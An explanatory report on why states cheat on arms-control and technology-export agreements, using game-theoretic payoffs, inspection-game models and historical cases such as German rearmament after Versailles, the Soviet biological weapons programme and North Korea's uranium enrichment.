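# Cheating on arms-control and technology-export agreements: when secret advantages make cooperation unstable

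## Why would a state break an agreement it wanted?

In arms control agreements, states accept limits on the number, type, location, or testing of their weapons. In technology-export agreements, states that can make a sensitive technology agree not to sell it to certain buyers. The governments involved often distrust one another, and no court or police force can make them comply, so they constantly worry about secret violations.

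The modern idea of arms control dates from around 1960, when the United States and the Soviet Union were building nuclear weapons against each other. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), credits the most widely used definition to two American strategists, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. Their *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) defined arms control as cooperation between potential enemies over their military forces. Schelling and Halperin held that rivals share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, keeping down the cost and danger of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes.

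In the late 1950s, claiming common interests with Moscow came close to being "soft on Communism", Jervis recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*. Even hardened cold warriors conceded that enemies can find something to agree on, but Schelling and Halperin located the common interest in military policy itself, where earlier thinkers had seen the sharpest conflict. In *The Future of Arms Control*, Schelling put this in terms of game theory: military preparation is not a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, so some bargains leave both sides better off.

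States strike such bargains less often than one would expect if they exist. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put world military spending for 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2% of world output, and most arming goes on without any agreed limit. They find this stranger than war, which is also costly but is rare, whereas states arm everywhere and always have. A recent example is New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. It expired in early 2026, leaving the two countries without such a cap for the first time in decades, as Lewis and Stein (2026) note in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

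The obvious explanation for why these agreements fail is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman regard this as half an answer at best, since a state could dispel the fear by letting inspectors in. For them, the real puzzle is why states so often refuse. But to understand the fear itself, we first need to explain why a government that sincerely wanted a limit would break it.

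### The four payoffs

Suppose two rivals, A and B, would both save money and run less risk if neither built a certain weapon. Each can comply with a limit on the weapon or advance despite it. A state's payoff is C when both comply, T when it advances and the rival does not respond, R when both race openly, and S when it complies while the rival advances.

| | B complies | B advances |
|---|---|---|
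| **A complies** | A: C = 2.5; B: C = 2.5 | A: S = 0.6; B: T = 3.2 |
| **A advances** | A: T = 3.2; B: S = 0.6 | A: R = 1.0; B: R = 1.0 |

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's study of what it would take for two powers to pause the development of advanced AI, calculates each state's payoff from holding back or advancing. The payoff is the value a state stands to enjoy, multiplied by the chance that no catastrophe destroys it, minus costs. Survival is worth 1, and full strategic control over the rival is worth another 4, which the two states split evenly unless one of them breaks out alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both hold back, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing the technology costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Mutual compliance therefore gives each state 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, and an open race gives each 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. A state that successfully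 advances alone gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2, while the state that waited gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Gan chose the inputs to illustrate the problem, not from measurements, and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. But the ordering (T highest, then C, R and S) carries over to other weapons. The same calculation would describe a Cold War arms race fairly well if nuclear war replaced the AI catastrophe.

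If B complies, A gets 2.5 by complying and 3.2 by advancing. If B advances, A gets 0.6 by complying and 1.0 by advancing. A therefore does better by advancing whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. Both advance, and each ends up with 1.0 when each could have had 2.5. The difference of 1.5 is the whole value of the agreement to each state; in Gan's example, 0.9 of it is lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 is money saved.

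Game theorists know this structure as the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), its discovery usually goes to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two of the mathematicians whom the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, recruited after the Second World War to think scientifically about strategy. The name comes from a story that Albert Tucker told about two prisoners: each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both kept silent. (Textbooks use other letters. There R stands for the "reward" of mutual cooperation and P for the "punishment" when both defect, so a reader who moves between the two should take care.)

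A only has to know its own payoffs to have a reason to cheat. It does not have to think B is malicious, or even know what B wants. Two motives push A toward cheating, which *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) distinguishes as offensive and defensive. The offensive motive is the extra 0.7 that A gains by cheating when B complies. The defensive motive is the 0.4 that A saves by cheating when B also cheats. Even a peaceful government can have the defensive motive, and its rival cannot easily tell which motive it is acting on.

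### Why a promise is not enough

Suppose A and B promise each other to comply, and both mean it. Their promises don't change the payoffs of 2.5 and 3.2. A convincing promise from A makes it safer for B to advance, because B then expects A to comply, and advancing is B's best move against a complying rival.

Within a country, contracts avoid this problem because a court can fine whoever breaks them, which changes the payoffs. Jervis stresses that no authority can make and enforce law between states. Today's leaders also cannot bind their successors, so a government may sign an agreement in good faith and a later one, with other values or a new opportunity, may break it.

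Robert Bowie, who directed Harvard's Center for International Affairs, argued in the 1960 *Arms Control* issue of *Daedalus* that the United States should put no weight on Soviet promises but could trust the Soviets to pursue their own interests as they saw them. He concluded that agreements should be written so that compliance served those interests better than evasion.

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On compliance* that no empirical procedure can settle whether states generally keep their agreements or break them whenever it suits them. People bring one assumption or the other to the evidence. This is a fair objection to reading the table as a prediction, because the table does not show that any particular government will cheat. It is still sensible to design agreements for a rival who is tempted to cheat. If the rival turns out to be honest, the negotiator has paid for some unnecessary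 inspections, which is a much smaller mistake than planning for an honest rival and meeting a tempted one.

A better objection is that T may not exceed C. Jervis contrasts the prisoner's dilemma with the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau in which hunters eat best if everyone stays at his post, but any of them may run after a rabbit if he doubts the rest. Each hunter likes mutual cooperation best and abandons it only out of fear that the others will, so reassurance can restore it. If T in the table fell from 3.2 to 2.0, A and B would be in a Stag Hunt, and a believable promise would help a good deal.

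Which game two rivals are playing depends partly on which outcomes their officials consider. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if it alone built one, and would be much worse off if Russia alone did. If both built, they would have spent a lot of money without changing their positions. The army concluded that, on balance, Britain should build. The possibility that neither side might build does not appear in the memorandum.

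Players can also sustain cooperation if they expect to meet repeatedly with no fixed end, because each can threaten to stop cooperating for good the first time the other defects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash noted in comments on Flood and Dresher's work that two players who both follow this rule have no reason to depart from it. This holds only if both care enough about later rounds and can see what the other did in the last one. A state that breaks an agreement in secret keeps the other from seeing its defection.

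### What counts as cheating

Cheating means secretly breaking an agreement while appearing to keep it. The secrecy matters because it lets a state get T. Suppose A announces that it is leaving the agreement and starts to build. B starts too, and both end up in the race, where A gets 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it got under the agreement. A state with these payoffs gains nothing by leaving openly unless its view of the agreement, or of its chances in a race, has changed. Coe and Vaynman also contrast open reneging, which meets an immediate response, with covert cheating, which may go unnoticed long enough for the state to finish arming.

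Open withdrawal is therefore different from cheating, and Bowie wanted treaties to permit it at any time or after brief notice. A party that suspected a violation could then suspend its own obligations at once, without having to prove its case, and all parties would remember to maintain defences that would protect them if the treaty broke down. He admitted that states might leave more readily if leaving did not break their word. Suspending only part of an agreement can also work. After the Communist side brought aircraft into North Korea in violation of the Korean armistice, the United States suspended some of the limits on new weapons in the South, and the armistice stayed in force.

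Governments can also disagree in good faith about what a text forbids. Bowie expected every agreement to contain ambiguous provisions, and thought a tribunal might help settle the disputes they cause. Violations can also happen without a government's order. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, a study of arms races in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, lists "problems of interpretation" and "problems of control" as sources of uncertainty separate from deliberate misrepresentation. Control can fail even in a tightly run military. Jervis notes that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes. The risk is greater with firms. If a company ships forbidden parts without its government's knowledge, the shipment breaks the limit, but the government is cheating only if it learns of the shipment and covers for the company.

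These cases look much alike from outside. The rival can see the forbidden part but not whether the government authorized it, and a government that is cheating will readily claim that it misread the agreement or that an exporter acted without permission.

Some governments want an agreement mainly because it binds the other side. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, all the powers that signed naval limits between the world wars sought an advantage within the agreed terms, and Germany and Japan also sought one by cheating.

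In a supplier agreement, exporting states agree not to sell a technology to certain buyers. The payoffs can be ordered as they are in arms control. An exporter that sells while the others hold back has the market to itself, while one that holds back as another sells loses the order and sees the buyer get the technology anyway. But the cheater's gain is mostly commercial. It gets no military advantage over the other suppliers, which may well be its allies. Companies usually make the sales, not ministries, so it is harder to tell whether a state is cheating or a firm is breaking the state's rules. The buyer never signed the agreement and has good reason to help hide the deal.

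### What makes the temptation large or small

The incentive to cheat shown in the table depends on a state's chances of evading the limits without prompt detection, how badly the evasion would upset the military balance, and whether and how fast the victims could restore that balance. Bowie included all three among the questions he wanted a government to ask about the other parties before signing.

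How long a state can hide a violation depends a good deal on the weapon. To rebuild a large conventional army, a state must run factories for a long time, and Bowie thought even moderate inspection would make that risky. Inspectors are very unlikely to find nuclear material that a state has already produced, because it fits into a small space and needs no further activity.

A cheater's secret advantage is what it gains over a complying rival before the rival finds out and responds. This advantage doesn't necessarily grow the longer the cheating stays hidden. A stock of nuclear material might stay secret for decades and still be worth little without missiles or aircraft to deliver it, which are harder to hide. People with the same facts can also disagree widely about how large the advantage is. Jervis recounts that when American officials argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen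 bomb, opponents believed the country had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates believed a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe.

No outside force will respond to a violation, so the rival has to do it. If the rival can rearm quickly, or still holds weapons that the violation does not threaten, it loses little by having complied and can wait for clear evidence. Otherwise, it may discover the violation too late to respond effectively. A violation that reaches its goal before the rival can respond is called a breakout, and only a breakout gives the cheater the payoff of 3.2. If the rival finds out in time, it starts to race, because racing gives it 1.0 and waiting would give it 0.6. The cheater is then in the race too and also gets 1.0. A state that cheats on a complying rival therefore gives up a certain 2.5, and it gains 0.7 if the violation succeeds but loses 1.5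 if the rival responds in time.

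## How soon and how surely must cheating be caught for it not to pay?

Whether cheating is worth the gamble depends on the odds of being caught in time. Let p be the chance that B discovers A's violation while B can still respond usefully. The time B has for this is its response window. If A cheats, it gets R = 1.0 with probability p and T = 3.2 with probability 1 − p. A therefore does at least as well by complying when

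C ≥ pR + (1 − p)T

Collecting the terms in p gives p(T − R) ≥ T − C, and so

p ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

The fraction on the right is the deterrence threshold, the lowest chance of timely detection at which cheating has no higher expected payoff than complying. With these payoffs it is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

A gains only 0.7 if its cheating succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so it comes out ahead only if it succeeds in more than two attempts out of three. The threshold is therefore low, which may seem surprising for a treaty on which a country's survival might depend. It is much higher when a breakout is worth more. If T were 10 and the other payoffs stayed the same, the threshold would be 7.5/9, or about 83%, and it would stay below 100% however large T became.

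The threshold also depends on what happens to A after discovery. Ikle (1960) pointed out in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection may not deter a violator who expects to gain more than he would lose from the consequences. If A lost nothing by being discovered, R would equal C and the threshold would be 100%, so even a nearly perfect monitoring system would not deter cheating. If B's response left A with 0 instead of 1.0, the threshold would fall to 0.7/3.2, or 22%. All of these figures depend on the assumption that B will respond.

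Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition as a limit on the chance of escaping detection. If a state gains d from undetected cheating and loses b from detected cheating, it complies when that chance is below 1/(1 + d/b). With d = 0.7 and b = 1.5, the limit is 68%.

The calculation assumes that A expects B to comply. If A expects B to cheat, A still does better by racing, and Gan notes that mutual racing remains an equilibrium however good the monitoring is. Meeting the threshold lets two states keep an agreement, but only if each believes that the other intends to comply.

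### Advantages that last until discovery

Some violations are ongoing rather than one-time gambles. A state that keeps more missiles than a treaty allows may get some benefit from them every year until its rival notices. Here we can read the same four payoffs as yearly amounts and ask how long the violation must stay hidden for cheating to be worthwhile.

A government usually cares less about a benefit the further off it is. The discount factor, β, is how much a payoff one year from now is worth today, as a fraction. With β = 0.9, a payoff of 1 next year is worth 0.9 now, and a payoff of C every year for ever is worth C/(1 − β), which is 25 when C is 2.5. Suppose A cheats and B discovers it after L years. A then gets T for L years and R in every year after that, which is worth

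[T(1 − β^L) + Rβ^L] / (1 − β)

A complies if this is no more than C/(1 − β). Multiplying both sides by 1 − β and rearranging gives

β^L ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

The right-hand side is unchanged, and β^L replaces p on the left. β^L is the weight A gives today to everything that happens after discovery, and it shrinks as discovery comes later.

If B takes five years to find the violation, cheating is worth 19.0 to A, less than the 25 from complying. If B takes fifteen years, cheating is worth 27.5. A breaks even if detection takes about 10.9 years, or only 1.7 years when T is 10.

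| Yearly payoff from cheating (T) | (T − C)/(T − R) | Longest lag that still deters, β = 0.9 | Longest lag that still deters, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 32% | 10.9 years | 5.1 years |
| 5 | 63% | 4.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 83% | 1.7 years | 0.8 years |
| 20 | 92% | 0.8 years | 0.4 years |

So B can be slow to catch cheating that brings a small advantage, but not cheating that brings a large one. Once T is large, doubling it cuts the tolerable lag by a little more than half. Impatience matters about as much. A government that expects to lose power soon, or that faces an emergency, has a low β and will cheat for an advantage that a more patient government would pass up.

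Which condition to use depends on how the violation benefits the violator. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) divides the whole field in nearly the same way, into "critical time" games, where the inspector wins only by finding the violation before a deadline, and "playing for time" games, where the violator's gain grows until discovery. It traces both ideas to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. The agency has estimated how long a state would need to turn each kind of nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb, from seven days for plutonium metal to a year for low-enriched uranium. These estimates are the deadlines for a state racing to build its first bomb. The year-by-year condition better describes a hidden surplus of tanks, which has no such deadline. Some violations fall between the two. For example, a state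 might steal nuclear material in small amounts, each worth little, until the last theft gives it enough for a bomb.

Avenhaus and Krieger's version of the year-by-year game has no discounting. The violator gains d per unit of time and incurs a single penalty b when caught, so it complies if the average time to discovery is shorter than b/d. Their example is a nuclear site that inspectors check thoroughly at the end of each year, with one extra visit at the end of the first, second or third quarter. If the extra visit always came at mid-year, the operator could count on six months before discovery. The inspector's best strategy is to choose the first quarter with probability 1/3, the second with 1/2 and the third with 1/6. The average time to discovery is then five and a half months for every starting date the operator might sensibly choose.

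Inspectors can also check fewer items per visit if they visit more often. Avenhaus and Krieger consider a store of 100 sealed casks of spent reactor fuel where the operator has broken one seal. They calculate that inspectors can cut the average time to discovery to six months by making one extra visit a year and checking 84 seals, two extra visits and checking 50 each time, or three extra visits and checking 46 each time.

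### How much monitoring the threshold takes

A negotiator cannot write "a 32% chance of detection" into a treaty, but can bargain over satellites, inspectors and visits. Gan connects the two by supposing that evidence of a violation turns up at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance of finding nothing in a response window of w months is then e^(−mw), so the chance of timely detection is

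p = 1 − e^(−mw)

For p to reach 32%, mw must be at least 0.383. With a twelve-month window, B needs 0.032 findings a month, or an average wait of about 31 months. Such a slow system can still deter cheating, even though B has only a year to respond, because findings come at random times and about a third come within the first year.

Only the product of m and w matters, so halving the window doubles the monitoring B needs. With six months to respond, B would need a finding every sixteen months on average. With T at 10 and a window of twelve months, it would need one about every seven months. B also needs part of the window to prepare its response. If B took four months to restart its own programme, it would have only eight of the twelve months to find the violation, and would need 50% more monitoring.

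This formula probably understates how much monitoring is needed to deter cheating. Gan assumes that every finding is true and that the cheater cannot affect the rate of detection, whereas a real cheater would look for the place and season in which its rival sees least. The formula also treats a finding in the last week of the window as just as bad for A as one in the first. Gan notes that with discounting, a late finding would hurt A less, so deterrence would take more monitoring.

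### When the inspector has a choice too

So far B's monitoring has been a fixed number. But inspections cost money and annoy the host, and B would rather not make them if A is complying anyway. Suppose an inspection costs B 0.1 and always finds a violation in time. Using the same payoffs, with B complying throughout until it discovers a violation, the game is:

| | A complies | A cheats |
|---|---|---|
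| **B inspects** | A: 2.5; B: 2.4 | A: 1.0; B: 0.9 |
| **B does not inspect** | A: 2.5; B: 2.5 | A: 3.2; B: 0.6 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable here. If B always inspects, A complies. If A always complies, B stops inspecting to save its 0.1. If B never inspects, A cheats, and then B wants to inspect again. The equilibrium is mixed, meaning each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

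B has to inspect 32% of the time, the same deterrence threshold as before, to make A indifferent between complying and cheating. An inspection lowers B's payoff by 0.1 whatever A does, but if A is cheating it also raises B's payoff by 0.4, from 0.6 if B waits to 1.0 in a race. B is therefore indifferent about inspecting when A cheats with probability 0.1/0.4, or 25%. On average A gets 2.5, the same as if it always complied, and B gets about 2.03.

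If A's temptation to cheat, T, rises to 10, B inspects 83% of the time, but A still cheats 25% of the time. If inspections instead become half as expensive, A cheats only 12.5% of the time, but B still inspects 32% of the time. In this equilibrium each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs, so a government that inspects more because its rival is more tempted may not see less cheating.

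Avenhaus finds the same pattern among passengers on Munich's public transport. The best rate of ticket checks is the fare divided by the fine, and the share of passengers who travel without a ticket is the cost of a check divided by the fine. At these rates, the fines should exactly cover the cost of the checks. In 1997, though, the city treasurer complained that the inspectors recovered only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suspects this was partly because regular fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could start checking.

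Suppose next that inspections find a violation only half the time. To keep A's overall risk of being caught at 32%, B now has to inspect 64% of the time, compared with only 35% if inspections work 90% of the time. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, proves a general result of this kind: "the better the verification technology, the less often it will be employed." He calls it a paradox of information, one of several that arise when the inspected state can anticipate what the inspector will do. So a fall in the number of inspections does not show that verification has worsened. In the example, A also cheats less under the better inspections, 28% of the time instead of 50%, because B gains more from each inspection and so finds one worthwhile at a lower level of suspicion.

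### Inspections that run out

Treaties often give inspectors a fixed number of visits. Dresher studied this limit at Rand in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962). One of his examples was inspecting items from an assembly line under a limit on military production. The other was a ban on nuclear tests, where seismographs record tremors that might be earthquakes or explosions, and inspectors may visit only some of the sites. Avenhaus and Krieger think Dresher's was probably the first true inspection game in the open literature.

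A small example with the same payoffs shows the difficulty. Two tremors will occur, B may visit the site of only one, and A can hide one nuclear test behind either. A can see whether B has already used its visit. Suppose B visits the first site with probability p.

- If A tests at the first tremor, it loses 1.5 with probability p and gains 0.7 otherwise. On average it gains 0.7 − 2.2p over complying.
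- If A waits, it can test safely at the second tremor once B has used its visit, and otherwise it complies. On average it gains 0.7p.

B does best to make these equal, which happens at p = 0.7/2.9, or 24%. A then expects to gain 0.17 from the game, and no other p would make this lower. B visits the first site less than half the time because saving its visit deters A at the second tremor.

Suppose A cannot see whether B has made its visit. B can pick one of the two sites at random, so a test at either tremor carries a 50% risk. This is above 32%, so A complies. The same visit would fail to deter A if A could watch for it. Avenhaus reports a similar result for inspections spread over a year, where a smaller penalty is enough to make the inspected state comply if it cannot observe them. A visit to a site in a foreign country is hard to hide from the host, but monitoring by camera or satellite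 is closer to the unobserved case.

Michael Maschler, another game theorist, took up Dresher's problem in 1966. *On the Inspection Game* (Ferguson and Melolidakis) recounts that he thought it reasonable to assume that an inspector could announce its strategy in advance while the inspected state could not. A state planning to break a treaty can hardly publish how often it will cheat. Announcing the strategy helps the inspector a good deal. In the game with one inspection, B could bind itself to inspect 33% of the time, slightly above the threshold. A would then get 2.5 by complying and 2.47 by cheating, so it would comply every time, and B would get 2.47, up from 2.03 without the announcement. In the game with two tremors, A would still cheat once B had used up its visit, but not before. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves that, for any number of periods and inspections,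 if the inspector can commit to its schedule, the inspected state acts legally as long as inspections remain.

But B has to follow through on what it announces. Once A is complying, B can save money by quietly skipping inspections, and A knows this. One solution is a standing agency. Avenhaus and Krieger describe the IAEA as having a fixed budget and a frequency of visits set by international agreement, so it cannot cut back on inspections when everyone seems to be complying.

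Von Stengel also lets the inspected state violate the agreement several times, with a different reward each time, as in the series of thefts that ends in a bomb. In his model, the best probability of inspecting at each stage depends on how many periods and inspections remain and on how heavy the penalty is relative to the reward, but not on how many violations have already succeeded. The inspector can therefore set this probability even though it would not know about a theft that happened in its absence.

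### False alarms

Dresher assumed that inspectors make no mistakes, but real inspectors do. Their mistakes became central to the subject after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which commits most countries not to acquire nuclear weapons. The IAEA had to decide whether a gap between a plant's records and its measured stock of nuclear material was due to theft or measurement error. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes this as a new phase in the field, when researchers began to combine game theory with statistics. Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty did much of this work. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) later treated inspection in general as an extension of a statistical test, in which the inspector must choose between "complied" and "cheated". It differs from an ordinary test of data from nature because the party that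 produces the data may be trying to mislead the inspector.

False alarms weaken deterrence because they make compliance worth less. Suppose B starts to race after any alarm, and a complying A has a 10% chance of setting one off by accident. Compliance is then worth 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 2.35 to A, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 32% to 0.85/2.2, or 39%. With a 20% chance of a false alarm, it rises to 45%. If the risk of a false alarm is 10% every year, two honest states have about a 65% chance of ending up in a race within a decade. If B can send someone to check before it reacts, and clearing up the mistake lowers A's payoff by only 0.1, the required chance of detection hardly changes. Much of the value of on-site visits probably comes from clearing up false alarms in this way.

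False alarms also create a problem for the inspector. If B were certain that A was complying, every alarm would be false, and B would do better not to look. Avenhaus shows that steady compliance is therefore not an equilibrium when B is free to decide whether to verify. It becomes one if B always verifies and announces beforehand how readily it will raise an alarm. B should then accept the lowest rate of false alarms at which A still prefers to comply. This rate is above zero because, in his model, a test that never raises a false alarm also misses every violation.

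A verification system must therefore be judged by its risk of false accusations as well as its chance of detecting cheating. In the 1970s, American intelligence agencies rated their ability to verify a limit by the chance of detection alone, with "high confidence" meaning 90% to 100%. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, objects that a government could score 100% by declaring a violation whatever the evidence. He instead describes a verification system by a curve that gives the chance of a correct accusation for each chance of a false one. The system determines the curve, and the government picks a point on it according to how much it fears missing a violation and how much it fears accusing an innocent partner.

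O'Neill was answering Reagan administration officials who wanted verification to leave as little ambiguity as possible. He gives an example in which a government rightly prefers the system that leaves it less sure what to believe. The inspected state knows how much it wants to cheat, but the observing government does not. A test returns either "guilty" or "innocent", and O'Neill solves the game for a poorer test and a better one.

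| | Poorer test | Better test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "guilty" if the state cheated | 30% | 76% |
| Chance of "guilty" if the state complied | 20% | 10% |
| How often the state cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance that it cheated, after "guilty" | 63% | 50% |
| Chance that it cheated, after "innocent" | 50% | 3% |

In 1,000 cases with the better test, the state cheats in 116, and the test flags 88 of these. It complies in the other 884, and the test flags 88 of those too. A "guilty" result is therefore as likely to be false as true, because the test deters so well that few guilty cases are left to find. The observing government is still better off, with an average payoff of 0.89 compared with 0.73 under the poorer test, but it cannot tell whether a given alarm is true. *Compliance Quantified*, Avenhaus and Canty's 1996 book, observes in its chapter *Inspector Leadership* that inspected parties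 behave legally in the vast majority of cases. Where that holds, even a good treaty inspection system may produce mostly false alarms.

A better test can even lead to more cheating. In another of O'Neill's examples, cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3% after the observer improves its test. The new test is especially good at clearing innocent states, as when a treaty lets inspectors drill for radioactivity after a suspicious tremor. The observer responds by accusing more cautiously, and cuts its rate of false accusations by 13.5 percentage points and its rate of correct ones by only half a point. The inspected state expects the extra caution and cheats slightly more. Both sides still prefer the new test, so a small rise in cheating does not always mean that verification has got worse.

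### Deterred rivals and safe ones

At the 32% threshold, a rational A with Gan's payoffs gains nothing by cheating, but if A cheats anyway, it succeeds about 68% of the time. Gan treats deterring a breakout and keeping it from succeeding as separate standards. To keep a breakout's chance of success below x, B needs a monitoring rate of at least ln(1/x)/w. With a window of twelve months and a tolerated chance of 10%, B needs 0.19 findings a month, six times the rate that deters. A tolerated chance of 1% requires twelve times the rate that deters.

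Whether B needs the stricter standard depends on what kind of state A might be. In *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, Weissenberger (1991) supposes that the other party may be a Complier, a Deterrable or a Violator, and the monitoring state has to guess which. A Complier keeps the agreement without any threat of detection, so monitoring it brings only costs and false alarms, and Weissenberger finds that it is sometimes best not to verify at all. The threshold is meant to deter a Deterrable. A Violator will cheat anyway, so B's only protection is to find the violation in time. If B thought there was a 10% chance that A was a Violator, monitoring at the threshold would leave an almost 7% risk that A breaks out successfully. Monitoring at the rate that stops nine attempts in ten would reduce that risk to 1%.

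B may also misjudge a perfectly rational rival, because it cannot see A's payoffs. A 32% chance of detection deters A only if a breakout is worth no more than 3.2 to it. If a breakout is worth 5, A expects 3.7 from cheating and 2.5 from complying, so it will cheat. A 90% chance of detection would deter A even if a breakout were worth 16.

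## How long have secret violations stayed hidden?

In the year-by-year examples, a rival had between less than one year and almost eleven years to find a violation, depending on how much the cheater gained from it. Four well-documented cases show how quickly governments have found real violations: Germany's rearmament after the First World War, the Soviet biological weapons programme, North Korea's uranium enrichment and Syria's reactor.

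"Discovery" can mean any of three events, years apart. Officials first suspect a violation, later become sure of it, and later still announce it. The date they become sure usually matters most for deterrence, because few governments will give up an agreement they value over a suspicion.

### Germany under the Versailles limits

The Treaty of Versailles, which took effect in January 1920, limited the German army to 100,000 men, abolished its general staff, and forbade tanks, heavy artillery, submarines and military aircraft. Allied inspectors could go anywhere in Germany as often as they wished, an unprecedented right.

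*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) reports that the German army tried to evade the terms of the Treaty of Versailles from the start. It quickly re-created the general staff under another name. By the summer of 1920 the Allies were threatening to occupy German territory if Berlin did not comply. In December 1924 their inspectors reported that Germany still had a general staff, was recruiting and training volunteers, and held more military equipment than the treaty allowed, so these violations had stayed hidden for at most five years.

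Other violations lasted longer. After a 1922 treaty, the German and Soviet armies began working together in secret, and almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers eventually trained at Lipetsk in Russia. Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, exposed this cooperation in a speech to the German parliament in December 1926. The Allies had long known everything else in his speech. They disbanded their inspectorate the next month, with most disputes unresolved.

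Krupp, a German arms manufacturer, began designing tanks in 1925, and the Allies never discovered them. The work had gone on for ten years when Hitler openly renounced the Treaty of Versailles's limits on German arms in March 1935.

Koch and colleagues judge that no single violation of the 1920s had a dramatic military effect, but together they laid the foundations for Hitler's rearmament. In 1935, after fifteen years of German evasion, Hitler announced an army of 500,000 men. But when German troops marched into the demilitarised Rhineland a year later, they were still so weak that historians think French or British forces could quickly have made them withdraw.

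### Soviet biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. Britain had proposed on-site inspections, but the American and Soviet negotiators deleted them from the final text, according to the University of Maryland.

By then the Soviet government had decided to build a new generation of these weapons. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) dates the programme to a secret decree of 1971. A further decree in 1973 created Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that ran much of the work. The programme came to employ about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 sites. It breached the convention from the day the convention took effect, in March 1975.

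Western governments grew suspicious in 1979, when anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. In PBS Frontline's interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, the former British defence intelligence officer says that by the mid-to-late 1980s he and his colleagues firmly believed there was a large secret programme, though many academics did not. He explains that "you have to be very sure of your ground" before making such a serious accusation in public.

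The British became sure that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to them in October 1989. The convention had been in force for fourteen and a half years, and the outbreak in Sverdlovsk had happened ten years earlier.

Britain and the United States still said nothing in public. Hoffman (2010) recounts in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* that President Bush did not mention the programme to Mikhail Gorbachev at their summit that December, when they had many other urgent matters to discuss, including the future of Germany. The British and American ambassadors protested privately in May 1990. Internal Soviet documents that Hoffman published show that senior officials debated how much to admit and decided to keep denying the programme. In August the Soviet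 foreign minister still told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons."

Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Pasechnik's name first appeared in the British press in January 1993, in The Spectator (1993), more than three years after he defected.

Davis says that Pasechnik described a strategic programme, one that could change the outcome of a whole war, and that its preferred agents were probably smallpox and plague. Outsiders still don't know exactly how far the work got. Zilinskas (2016) notes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the programme's records remain classified and that high-level Russian officials under Vladimir Putin have gone back to calling it defensive.

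### North Korea's uranium enrichment

In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised the United States that it would freeze the reactors and related facilities at Yongbyon, which could supply plutonium for bombs. In return, it would receive two power reactors of a less worrying type and 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year. Bombs can also be made from enriched uranium, in which machines such as centrifuges have raised the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction.

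The Framework did not mention enrichment. However, the former CIA analyst Froscher (2019) points out in the history *North Korea's Nuclear Program* that the Framework required North Korea to take steps towards carrying out an earlier declaration with South Korea, which ruled out enrichment plants. A secret enrichment programme therefore violated the declaration directly and the Framework indirectly.

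American officials have given very different dates for the start of North Korea's uranium-enrichment program, as Kerr shows in *North Korea's Uranium-Enrichment Efforts Shrouded in Mystery*. One official cited odd purchases from 1994, another said the program began in about 1998, and a CIA report of November 2002 dated the start to about two years earlier. Kerr finds that most of the information suggests a start between 1997 and 1999.

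The US Congressional Research Service (2002) says that intelligence about a North Korean enrichment programme had been building up since 1998. In 1999 the US Department of Energy reported that North Korea was at the first stage of enrichment, with help from Pakistan.

In June 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that North Korea had at least a research project. In July they learned that it was acquiring many more centrifuges than they had thought, and by September they believed it was moving to production. An American envoy, James Kelly, confronted the North Koreans in early October, and Washington announced the result on 16 October. If the programme began in 1998, it had stayed hidden for about four years. Official estimates of the start date give a range of two to eight years.

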